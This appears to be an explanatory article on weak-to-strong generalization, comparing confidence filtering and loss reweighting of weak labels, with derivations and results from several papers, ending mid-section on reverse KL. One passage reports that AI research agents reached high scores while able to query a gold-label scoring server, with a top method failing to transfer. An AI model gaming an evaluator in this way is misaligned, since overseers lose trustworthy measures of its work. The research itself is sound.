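# Confidence thresholding and loss reweighting of weak labels for strong students

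## What are weak labels, and why would anyone discard some of them?

A weak label is a training label from a model or person (the weak supervisor) that is less capable than the model learning from it (the strong student). Some weak labels are wrong, and a student that fits all of them will learn the mistakes along with the task. To limit this, a developer can discard the labels that look unreliable or give them less weight during training. Either way, the developer has to guess which labels are wrong, usually without gold labels, which are labels that researchers treat as correct.

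Machine learning researchers have long studied unreliable labels, but the case of a strong student comes from a worry about AI safety. Developers shape language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code is safe to run, so the reviewer would be a weak supervisor of a strong student. This case is hard to study directly, because when people cannot judge the answers, there are no gold labels to grade the student against. The team therefore used a small language model in place of the human and a large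 one as the student, on tasks with known answers.

### The three-step experiment

First, the researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on gold labels for half of a task's dataset. The supervisor then answers the unseen questions in the other half, and the researchers fine-tune a large model, the student, on those answers, which are the weak labels. Last, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on gold labels. Its test score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could do with gold labels. Naive training uses all the weak labels at full weight in the second step, and it is the baseline that any filter has to beat.

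Burns and colleagues ran this on models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They used 22 language benchmarks turned into yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles in which the model must find the best move, and the private data behind ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which of two responses a person will prefer. To compare results across tasks they defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

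$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on gold labels.

With naive training, the student beat its supervisor in virtually every setting. On the language benchmarks it recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors, passed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, and fell as the student grew. On reward modelling, PGR was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%, which is discouraging because this task is the closest to how developers train assistants. The research group EleutherAI later repeated the language experiments on open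 models, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The student beat the supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to measure.

The stand-in may give better results than the real case would. Burns and colleagues point out that large models learn much more in pretraining about how people write and think than about how small models err. A future student may therefore copy human mistakes more easily than current students copy a small model's mistakes. The pretraining data also contain human-level answers to many of the test tasks, so the student may need only slight guidance towards something it has already seen.

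### Reading PGR without being misled

Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, had Llama2-7B supervise Llama2-13B on a test of everyday moral judgement from the ETHICS benchmark. The supervisor's accuracy was 0.790, the naively trained student's 0.672 and the strong ceiling 0.842. So:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{0.672 - 0.790}{0.842 - 0.790} = \frac{-0.118}{0.052} \approx -2.3$$

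The student scored almost 12 points below its supervisor, but PGR is as low as −2.3 because the supervisor and ceiling are only 5.2 points apart, so each point of accuracy changes PGR by about 0.19. On one of the tasks in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the supervisor scores 64.70% and the ceiling is 93.40%. Each point there changes PGR by about 0.035, so the same 12-point loss would give a PGR of about −0.4.

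Guo and Yang also have a more extreme case. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B, and the naive student ended 2.4 points below its supervisor. The supervisor was only one point below the ceiling, so PGR was again about −2.4. A small drop in accuracy on arithmetic and a large one on moral judgement therefore get nearly the same score. Sometimes the supervisor even beats the ceiling, as Mistral-7B did on ETHICS (0.894 against 0.865). PGR is then meaningless, and Guo and Yang leave it blank. A mean PGR over several datasets can depend heavily on the one with the narrowest gap. Burns and colleagues report medians for their language tasks, which reduces this problem, but the raw accuracies are still worth checking.

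Papers also differ in what they use as the weak performance in PGR. Burns and colleagues use the score of a supervisor fine-tuned on the task, while *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses the score of small off-the-shelf chat models. PGR doesn't measure whether the weak labels were worth collecting, given that the gold labels used to build the supervisor could have trained the student directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a second ratio to measure this, dividing the error of the strong model trained directly on the few gold labels by the error of the student trained on weak labels. A ratio below 1 means that training on the weak labels gave a higher error than training directly on the gold ones.

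Some papers report a different quantity under a similar name. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, measure "recovery" from the untrained student instead of from the supervisor:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{trained student} - \text{untrained student}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{untrained student}}$$

Two of their naive-training results, with PGR worked out from the same accuracies, show how far apart the measures can be.

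| Task and student | Weak supervisor | Untrained student | Naive training | Strong ceiling | PGR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 0.83 | 12% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-7B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 37.0 | 52.9 | 0.35 | 70% |

On general knowledge, the student was far ahead of its supervisor before any training. Without training it would have had a PGR of 0.81, and naive training added 0.02. On chess, the untrained student scored zero in the required format, so matching the supervisor would already count as 54% recovery. Both measures are valid, but a recovery of 90% in one paper is not comparable to a PGR of 0.9 in another, because PGR compares the student with its supervisor and recovery compares it with the same student before training. The comparison with the untrained student can matter a good deal. In the chess experiments of Burns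 and colleagues, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

### Why fewer wrong labels may not mean a better student

A developer who knew which weak labels were wrong could improve the student by removing them. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) tested this by keeping only the weak solutions whose final answer matched the gold answer, a filter nobody could use in practice. With Llama2-7B as supervisor, the student's accuracy rose from 42.38% on all the weak data to 54.21% on the filtered data. With Mistral-7B, a better supervisor, it rose from 61.33% to 67.55%.

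A real filter relies on guesses about which labels are correct, and two numbers describe how well it did. Purity is the share of the kept labels that are correct, and the retention rate is the share of all weak labels that the filter kept. Purity alone is not enough to judge a filter, because the original experiment showed that students correct some of their supervisor's errors even without filtering. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with the supervisor on the questions it got wrong, although they were trained to agree. Their explanation is that a pretrained model already has a good grasp of many tasks, so the labels only have to indicate which task is wanted. A forum post, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), compares this to learning from a textbook full of typos, where a reader who knows how sentences work will not learn the typos. It also argues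 that the effect must eventually stop, because a strong enough student with enough data will learn to predict the typos too.

How much a student corrects its supervisor's errors depends on the kind of error. Nothing in the input predicts a random error, while a systematic error recurs on a recognisable kind of input, so the student can learn it as if it were part of the task. Burns and colleagues compared the two using simple classifiers built on a language model's internal features. A student that could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly barely improved on the supervisor, but one trained on gold labels randomly flipped to the same accuracy did far better than its labels. In another test, they wrote the supervisor's answer into each question so the student could easily copy it, and average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. A filter that mostly removes random errors is therefore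 removing errors the student would have corrected anyway, and it also discards good examples.

Filtering can discard more good examples than one might expect. In *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026), a vision-language model labels medical images, and a standard image classifier learns from those labels and a few gold ones. (The classifier is not a strong student in the sense used above, but the same arithmetic applies.) A confidence filter kept about 51% of the weak labels and raised their accuracy from 72.8% to 83.6%. Out of every 100 labels, it removed about 30 right ones and 19 wrong ones, so most of the discarded labels were correct. With 20 or fewer gold labels, training on the filtered set made the classifier slightly worse than training on the unfiltered one, by 0.005 to 0.007 in AUC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 50 or more gold labels, filtering made it better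 by 0.01 to 0.03. The filter improved label accuracy equally in both cases, so its effect depended on whether the classifier was shorter of data or of accurate labels.

Early attempts with strong students were not encouraging either. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were only about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once they reached 70% to 80%. EleutherAI dropped the 10% of labels that disagreed most with simple classifiers built on the student's internal features, and got worse results than with naive training.

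More recently, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had two people spend seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand, including naive training and training only on confident weak labels. The best PGR on a chat preference dataset was 0.23. A team of AI agents working on the same problem reached 0.97, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). However, the agents could submit attempts to a server that scored them against gold labels, and one of their best methods gave no significant gain when the researchers tried it on a production-scale model.

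### The choices that separate one method from another

Every method in this family attaches a confidence score to each weak label, a number that should rise with the chance that the label is correct. Training then minimises a weighted average of the student's losses,

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the ordinary loss on example $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Naive training sets every weight to one. Filtering picks a threshold and gives a weight of one to labels that score at or above it and zero to the rest. Reweighting lets the weight vary with the score, so a doubtful label still pulls on the student, only less. Guo and Yang try both.

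Many researchers fix the retention rate, for instance by keeping the top-scoring half of the labels, and this determines the threshold. Then only the ranking of the labels matters. Reweighting uses the scores themselves, so it depends more on calibration, which is how closely confidence matches actual accuracy. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the labels scored 0.8 are correct.

Methods differ in whose confidence they use. The supervisor's own confidence is the easiest to get, either from the probability it gives its answer or by checking whether its answer stays the same when the question is asked in several ways. But a supervisor can be confident and wrong. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* instead uses the student's estimate of whether it knows the answer to a question. If the estimate is above a threshold, the student's own answer replaces the weak label, so only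 the remaining questions rely on the supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a separate small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether its answer is correct. On general-knowledge questions, the labels this network selected had a purity of 0.98. The network needs gold labels for training, though they can come from a different dataset.

The last choice is when to select labels. A developer can score them once before training and then keep the training set fixed, or update the selection as the student learns. Small-loss selection, for example, keeps the examples on which the student currently has the lowest loss. Burns and colleagues' auxiliary confidence loss is a related method that strengthens the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the weak label, but doesn't discard any labels. Selecting during training makes use of what the student has learned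 so far, but by then the student may also have learned some of the errors it is supposed to catch.

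## What does dropping or down-weighting labels do to training?

In training, every example pushes the student's parameters towards giving that example's label. The gradient of the weighted loss adds up these pushes:

$$\nabla L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\nabla \ell_i$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ determines the direction and size of example $i$'s contribution to the update, and the weight scales that contribution. Dropping a label removes the contribution, and a weight of 0.5 halves it.

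If the confidence scores are any good, more of the total push now comes from correct labels. But the weights also change which inputs the student learns from, because a supervisor is more confident about some kinds of question than others. If $p(x)$ is how often an input occurs in the pool and $\bar w(x)$ is the average weight it gets, the student in effect trains on inputs with frequencies

$$p_w(x) \propto \bar w(x)\,p(x).$$

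Suppose half the questions are about history and half about law, and a filter keeps 60% of the history questions and 20% of the law questions. History then makes up 75% of the training set. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found a similar shift with their own filter, which favoured easier examples as well as correct labels.

A developer could undo the shift by giving each surviving law question three times the weight, but then a few examples would have a large influence on training. In *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023) found that this kind of unbiased reweighting can be much worse than other ways of selecting data, though they studied a slightly different problem, where the researcher picks the inputs before collecting their labels. Reweighting also can't undo the shift if the filter keeps no law questions.

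### How much is a doubtful label worth?

A simple model gives a rough answer. Let the true labels be +1 or −1, and let weak label $\tilde y_i$ be wrong with probability $e_i$, at random. A linear student estimates the direction that separates the two classes by adding up the inputs, each multiplied by its label and its weight:

$$\hat s = \sum_i w_i\,\tilde y_i\,x_i$$

A correct label adds to the signal and a wrong one subtracts the same amount. On average, example $i$ therefore contributes $w_i(1-e_i) - w_i e_i = w_i(1-2e_i)$ times as much signal as a gold label with a weight of one. It also contributes random scatter with a variance proportional to $w_i^2$, whether the label is right or wrong, as long as no single example carries much information. Dividing the squared signal by the variance gives

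$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i(1-2e_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For $n$ equally weighted gold labels, $n_{\text{eff}} = n$, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of gold labels that would be as useful as the weighted weak labels. For $n$ equally weighted labels with an average error rate of $e$, $n_{\text{eff}} = n(1-2e)^2$.

If 80% of 10,000 weak labels are correct, and a filter keeps 4,000 of them, 92% of which are correct, then 72% of the 6,000 labels it drops are also correct.

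| What the student trains on | Usable signal, in gold labels |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 labels, equal weights | 3,600 |
| The 4,000 most confident labels | 2,822 |
| All labels, each weighted by its accuracy (0.92 or 0.72) | 3,836 |
| All labels, each weighted by $1-2e$ (0.84 or 0.44) | 3,984 |

The filter removes more than four fifths of the wrong labels, but the student still does worse than with naive training because the discarded labels were as useful as about 1,160 gold labels. To match naive training with 4,000 labels, the filter would need a purity of 97.4%.

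The best weight follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which

$$\Big(\sum_i w_i(1-2e_i)\Big)^2 \le \sum_i w_i^2 \,\sum_i (1-2e_i)^2.$$

So $n_{\text{eff}}$ is at most $\sum_i (1-2e_i)^2$, with equality exactly when $w_i$ is proportional to $1-2e_i$. This gives zero weight to a label that is right half the time and positive weight to one that is right more often. In this model, dropping a label that is right more than half the time therefore always lowers $n_{\text{eff}}$ compared with weighting it correctly. The same reasoning applies to a preference pair if the judge's mistakes are random.

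With random flips, $1-2e$ is the probability that a label is genuine rather than a coin toss. For example, a label that is right 80% of the time is like one that is genuine 60% of the time and a coin toss the other 40%, since half the coin tosses come out right. Chiu, Wang and Kominers (2020), in *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion*, proved that the best weight is proportional to this probability, provided the noise adds the same expected loss for every version of the model. Scott and Zhang (2019), in *Learning from Multiple Corrupted Sources, with Application to Learning from Label Proportions*, minimised a bound on test error for several groups of labels with known error rates, and found that the best weight for a group of $n$ labels is proportional to $n(1-2e)^2$. This weight applies to the group's average loss after a correction that divides by $1-2e$, so in the linear case each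 example again gets a weight of $1-2e$.

Both results depend on how likely each label is to be wrong, which Scott and Zhang say is rarely known for individual inputs. A confidence score has to stand in for it, which is why Chiu and colleagues argue that the weights need calibrated confidence. Still, the table suggests that moderate errors in the weights do little harm. Weighting by plain accuracy gives doubtful labels too much weight, but it loses less than 4% of the best possible signal. Even exactly correct weights give only about 11% more signal than naive training.

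In this model, even a filter that keeps only correct labels must keep at least $(1-2e)^2$ of all labels to match naive training. That minimum is 4% for a pool that is 60% accurate, 16% for one that is 70% accurate, and 36% for one that is 80% accurate. This roughly fits the results of Burns and colleagues, whose filter kept 5% to 20% of the labels and stopped helping at 70% to 80% accuracy, though their students were large pretrained models, which are very different from a linear classifier trained from scratch.

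### What the calculation leaves out

The simplest omission from the table is the cost of training. If the developer's budget covers training on only 4,000 examples, the filtered set is worth 2,822 gold labels, while 4,000 labels picked at random are worth 1,440. Filtering is also better if weak labels are so cheap that the developer can always collect more. It looks bad in the table because the pool is fixed and training on all of it is treated as free.

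The model also assumes that errors are random, so they average out as the pool grows. Systematic errors don't average out, and when labels contain them, accuracy alone is not enough to set the weights. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) studied how to weight several supervisors for one linear student. The student can only learn errors it can represent, so a supervisor can make errors that don't harm the student. In one example, the supervisors have the same average squared error in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Li and Cai prove that weighting by the supervisors' raw errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting, measured by the student's error above the unavoidable minimum. Their results concern whole supervisors, but the same objection applies to weighting a single label only by its chance of being right.

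A large network can also memorise wrong labels by fitting them one by one, whereas a linear model with many more examples than parameters has to compromise between conflicting labels. *Compressing Features for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which image networks reached almost zero training error on random labels. Suppose a student gives a probability of 0.95 to the right answer on every question, and 80% of the labels are correct. Each correct label pushes with a strength of only 0.05 and each wrong one with 0.95, so in total the wrong labels push almost five times as hard as the correct ones. In a theoretical analysis of neural networks, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes how a student with plenty of data quickly learns the real patterns, and may later start to forget them as the wrong labels come to dominate the gradient. Burns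 and colleagues also saw strong students overfit to weak labels during fine-tuning.

If training continues until the student reproduces every label, giving a wrong label a weight of 0.44 only delays when the student learns it, while filtering it out (a weight of zero) removes it permanently. Reweighting therefore makes most sense when training stops early or the student can't fit every label.

### Soft labels already do some of the weighting

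A supervisor can pass on its probabilities (a soft label) instead of only its preferred answer (a hard label). Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the supervisor and the student, respectively, assign to the supervisor's preferred answer. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the student's output score is $q-p$ for a soft label and $q-1$ for a hard one. This is a special case of a formula in *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026).

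For a student that is undecided, with $q = 0.5$, a hard label pushes with a strength of 0.5. A soft label of 0.92 pushes with 0.42 and one of 0.72 with 0.22. Those are 84% and 44% of the full push, the same weights as in the table. If the supervisor is calibrated, so that $e = 1-p$, the soft-label loss splits exactly into two parts:

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q) = (1-2e)\,(-\log q) + e\,\big[-\log q-\log(1-q)\big]$$

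The first part is the hard-label loss with the weight $1-2e$. The second part is smallest at $q = 0.5$, so it discourages overconfidence. If the student gives 0.9 to an answer the supervisor rates at 0.72, the combined loss lowers the student's probability, whereas a weighted hard label would keep raising it. This makes it harder for the student to memorise doubtful labels, but it also penalises a student that has good reason to be more confident than its supervisor.

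Naive training on soft labels therefore already weights examples by confidence, in effect, so a confidence filter has less to add. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for their language and reward-modelling tasks, and found that their weak labels were usually well calibrated. But this weighting can't fully explain why their filter stopped helping, because they saw the same pattern on chess, where the labels were hard.

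Soft labels seem to help partly because they don't give the student a fixed answer to memorise. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh took images that many people had labelled and randomly drew one person's label for each image before each pass through the data. On average this gives the same gradient as a soft label, and the two methods performed about equally well. When they kept each drawn label for 50 passes instead, the loss on held-out images rose from 0.50 to 0.67. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) also found that models trained on hard labels began to overfit sooner. Soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% on a language inference dataset, but made no clear difference on a set of difficult images. In both papers the probabilities came from several people's votes, which are probably more reliable than one weak model's confidence in its own labels.

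A student trained on a weak model's labels can learn the model's bad calibration along with its answers. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that the more closely a student imitates its supervisor's probabilities, the closer its calibration error must be to the supervisor's. An overconfident supervisor also produces soft labels that are nearly hard, so most of the down-weighting disappears.

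*Born Again Neural Networks* (2018) suggested that soft labels may help mainly by giving more weight to examples on which the teacher is confident. *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation* (2020) tested this on small images and found that shuffled or random weights also beat ordinary training, so the teacher's confidence could not be the cause. That test used gold labels, so there were no wrong labels to suppress, and it doesn't settle whether confidence weighting helps with weak labels. It does show why experiments on confidence weighting should include random weights as a control.

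### How a student can learn inputs that the filter removed

A student can learn to answer questions of a kind it never trained on, if they are similar enough to ones it did train on. The signal calculation leaves this out, because it treats a dropped example as lost. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives conditions under which a student generalizes in this way. The paper divides the inputs into a covered set $S$, which has weak labels, and an uncovered set $T$, where the supervisor gives no label or is not confident enough. A confidence filter creates this division.

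The theory is meant to explain two effects. In pseudolabel correction, the student is more accurate on the covered inputs than the pseudolabels it trained on, which are labels that a model assigned to unlabelled data. In coverage expansion, the student also does well on the uncovered inputs. The theory does not involve random noise, because the supervisor always gives the same input the same label, right or wrong.

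The central idea is that inputs have neighbours, such as the paraphrases of a film review. Suppose the supervisor mislabels a review but labels most of its paraphrases correctly. A student that treats paraphrases alike can't copy the mistake without also getting the paraphrases wrong, so it reaches a lower training loss by ignoring the mistake.

For this to work, the correctly and wrongly labelled inputs have to be neighbours often enough. Write $\mathcal N(U)$ for all the neighbours of a set of inputs $U$. A pair of sets $(A, B)$ satisfies $(c,q)$-expansion if, for every $U \subset B$ with $P(U \mid B) > q$,

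$$P(\mathcal N(U)\mid A) > c\,P(U\mid B).$$

Any group that makes up more than a share $q$ of $B$ must have neighbours in $A$ whose share of $A$ is more than $c$ times the group's share of $B$. The theorems require this only of groups that the student's possible right and wrong answers could pick out.

For correction, $B$ is the correctly labelled inputs of one class and $A$ the wrongly labelled ones. Let $\alpha$ be the share of wrong labels in that class, $f$ the student, $\tilde y$ the weak labels and $y$ the true ones. If the student fits the weak labels well enough and always treats neighbours alike, then

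$$\text{err}(f,y\mid S) \le \text{err}(f,\tilde y\mid S) + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right).$$

Without expansion, the last term would be $\alpha$, since in the worst case the student's disagreements with the supervisor add to the supervisor's own errors. A larger $c$ lowers the bound, and it can fall below $\alpha$. For the uncovered inputs, the groups in $T$ need neighbours among both the correct and the wrong labels in $S$, and the bound becomes

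$$\text{err}(f,y\mid T) \le \max\left(q,\ \frac{\text{err}(f,\tilde y\mid S)-c\,\alpha}{c\,(1-2\alpha)}\right).$$

If the labels are 80% accurate, the student disagrees with 20% of them (as a perfect student would), and $q = 0$, then the bound on uncovered inputs is zero at $c = 1$ and 33% at $c = 0.5$. At $c = 0.25$, the theorem's conditions fail and there is no guarantee.

A filter that removes scattered inputs whose close neighbours stay in the training set may therefore do the student little harm. Removing every question on some topic is riskier, since those questions may have no neighbours left. Expansion then fails for that topic unless $q$ is at least as large as the topic's share of the dropped inputs. If the topic makes up 10% of them, the theorem can't guarantee an error below 10% on the dropped inputs, however pure the remaining labels are. So two filters with the same retention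 rate and purity can have quite different effects. Giving doubtful regions a small weight instead of none would keep them in the covered set, but this helps only if most of their labels are right, since the theory assumes $\alpha$ is below one half.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews. Their supervisor was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if it used "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if it used "horrible" more often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text model. The figures are the worst results from five training runs.

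| True class | Wrong weak labels | Measured $c$ | Bound on covered error | Student's error, covered | Student's error, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected its supervisor's labels on negative reviews, where expansion was strong, but not on positive ones, where it was weaker. It also did far better than chance on reviews that contained neither "incredible" nor "horrible". A student that only counted words could have put all its weight on those two, copied the supervisor's rule perfectly and learned nothing about the other reviews. So the result depends on what the student had already learned about language.

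This evidence comes from one dataset with a very simple supervisor. Finding the worst-expanding group exactly is computationally intractable, so the researchers retrained the student on different samples and took the lowest value they found. The true $c$ could be lower. They did not vary a confidence threshold, so the warning about removing whole regions is an inference from the theorem.

### Which inputs are worth keeping?

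A supervisor can be confident in a label that isn't useful to the student. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, argue that a student's gains depend on how many inputs contain both an easy pattern that the supervisor can use and a harder one that only the student can learn. For example, a review might contain the word "horrible" and also be ironic. The supervisor labels it correctly because of the word, and the student learns from it what the irony means, which later helps with ironic reviews that don't use the word. *From Linear to Nonlinear* finds the same mechanism and suggests selecting such inputs. A very high threshold could remove them instead, leaving only the most obvious reviews, if the harder pattern makes the supervisor less sure.

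In other theoretical work, dropping data sometimes beats training on all of it, because inputs are not all equally informative. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) gives two examples in which a classifier is trained on the whole dataset and then used to select which examples to keep for training a second classifier. The second classifier can be better than the first, even though the same data is used for both scoring and training. One of the selection rules drops the examples that the first classifier got wrong.

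Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, worked out which examples to keep when training a linear classifier if one model supplies the labels and another selects the examples. Easy examples are far from the selecting model's decision boundary, and hard ones are close to it. When data is abundant, the fraction kept is fixed and the selector is excellent, it is best to keep the easy examples if the labeller is poor and the hard ones if the labeller is also excellent. A poor labeller in this setup has a tilted boundary, so it mislabels examples between that boundary and the true one, and most easy examples lie outside that region.

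They found a similar switch on the ImageNet image dataset, where one model both supplied and selected the labels. Keeping easy examples worked better when that model had trained on 160,000 images, but keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. A weak supervisor is closer to the first case, which favours keeping the examples it finds easy. But the theorem only compares filters that keep the same number of examples. In simulations with a poor labeller, the team tried keeping only hard examples or a random subset, and the error was lowest when they kept everything.

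## Does the weak supervisor's own consistency pick out the good labels?

A developer can get a confidence score without any gold labels by asking the supervisor the same question several times in different words. The supervisor probably has some basis for an answer that stays the same, but may be guessing if the answer changes with the wording. Burns and colleagues had already tried a simple confidence filter, but Guo and Yang describe their work as the first to approach weak-to-strong generalization through the reliability of the labels. Their score uses only the supervisor's answers, unlike a scorer trained on its internal states, so a developer could in principle use it on human supervisors too.

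### Putting the question several ways

For multiple-choice questions, Guo and Yang put the options in a different order each time. A supervisor that tends to pick option A regardless of its content will then give inconsistent answers. For the math problems in GSM8K, they had GPT-4o rewrite the question without changing its meaning. GPT-4o is much stronger than any of their supervisors or students.

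Each question $x$ then has $N$ answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$, of which $K$ are distinct. If the distinct answer $\hat y_k$ occurs $n_k$ times, its estimated probability is $p(\hat y_k\mid x)=n_k/N$.

The filter works on whole questions. It computes the entropy of the answers, which is zero when they all agree and highest when they all differ,

$$S_{\text{ent}}(x)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(\hat y_k\mid x)\log p(\hat y_k\mid x),$$

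and keeps the question if its entropy is no higher than the median for the dataset. The reweighting method works on single answers. It multiplies the loss on answer $a_i$ by

$$S_{\text{prob}}(x_i,a_i)=\frac{e^{p(a_i\mid x)/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{p(\hat y_k\mid x)/T}},$$

where $T=0.2$ is a temperature. A lower temperature gives the most common answer a larger share of the weight.

In an example from the paper, a supervisor answers five versions of a question with 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%. The answers 5% and 10% each have probability 0.4, and 2% has probability 0.2, so the entropy is 1.05. Each occurrence of 5% or 10% gets a weight of $e^{2}/(2e^{2}+e)\approx 0.42$, and the single 2% gets 0.16. Other patterns of five answers give the following results.

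| Pattern of answers | Entropy | Weight of commonest answer | Weight of rarest answer | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four and one | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Two, two and one | 1.05 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| All different | 1.61 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If a question with a four-to-one split passes the filter, the student can train on the minority answer at full weight. Reweighting almost removes the minority answer, but it never drops a question completely, and five contradictory answers still get a fifth of the weight of five matching ones. The filter is also coarser than its formula suggests, because five answers can produce only seven different entropy values. Many questions therefore tie at the threshold, and the filter may keep more than half of the questions.

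The score ranks labels correctly. When Guo and Yang used Llama2-7B as the supervisor, the weak labels became steadily less accurate as entropy rose on all four datasets they tested.

### How much the students gained

The datasets were HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for a passage), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), the ETHICS test of moral judgement, and GSM8K. Llama2-7B supervised Llama2-13B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. Mistral-7B also supervised Llama3-8B. The four datasets and four model pairs gave 16 combinations.

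Asking each question several times also produces more training data, so each method has two versions. The full version trains on every reworded question that the method keeps. The matched version trains on a sample of these with as many examples as naive training uses, so its results don't depend on having more data. The table gives the gain in accuracy over naive training, averaged across the four model pairs.

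| Method | HellaSwag | MMLU | ETHICS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, matched | +1.4 points | +0.8 | +14.6 | +0.6 |
| Filtering, full | +3.6 | +1.2 | +14.3 | +0.7 |
| Reweighting, matched | −0.3 | +2.9 | +7.1 | +0.6 |
| Reweighting, full | +3.0 | +2.5 | +13.6 | +1.3 |

Matched filtering beat naive training in 14 of the 16 combinations, tied in one and lost in one. Matched reweighting beat it in 13 and lost in three. Both lost on HellaSwag with Llama2-7B supervising Llama2-13B, where naive training scored 0.812, filtering 0.800 and reweighting 0.767. The supervisor scored 0.801, so reweighting made the student clearly worse than the model it learned from. Full filtering uses more data than matched filtering but didn't always do better. When Llama2-7B supervised Mistral-7B on MMLU, full filtering scored 0.458, while matched filtering and naive training both scored 0.509.

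The win counts are less decisive than they look, because three of the four model pairs share a supervisor and the paper reports only one result per combination, without error bars. The gains also depend heavily on ETHICS. Without it, the average gain is 0.9 points for matched filtering and 1.1 for matched reweighting.

A remedy can easily look good on ETHICS, because naive training did badly there. In all four pairs the naive student scored below its supervisor, and the students averaged 0.670 against the supervisors' 0.816. Matched filtering raised the students' average to 0.816, no higher than the supervisors'. Wrong labels are unlikely to be the only cause of the naive students' low scores, since Llama2-7B was right about 79% of the time, yet Llama3-8B scored only 60.5% after training on its answers. The students trained for three passes through the data, so overfitting may have contributed.

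On GSM8K, all the accuracies were between about 6% and 13%, even with gold labels. The prompt required the number before the explanation, so the models couldn't work through the problem before answering. Matched filtering gained 0.3 or 0.4 points in three of the four pairs, which is four or five of the 1,319 test questions.

The experiment also lacks a control student trained on the reworded questions with no selection. The naive student saw each question once, with its options in one order, while the other students could see the same question in several orders. Seeing several orders may help on its own, since a student can't learn to favour option A if the options keep moving, and this effect can't be ruled out without the control.

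In the matched results, filtering beat reweighting in all four pairs on HellaSwag and ETHICS, and reweighting beat filtering in all four on MMLU. Losing half the questions may do more harm on MMLU because it covers so many subjects. That would fit the earlier argument that filtering harms a student when it removes whole regions of the input, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

### Reverse KL: favouring confident labels without a threshold

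The median cut-off and the temperature of 0.2 are both somewhat arbitrary. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, avoid a threshold by changing the loss function. Suppose the supervisor gives answer $k$ a probability of $p_k$ and the student gives it $q_k$. Ordinary training on soft labels minimises the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the supervisor's. The alternative is the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the two:

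$$\text{forward: }\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}\qquad\qquad \text{reverse: }\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

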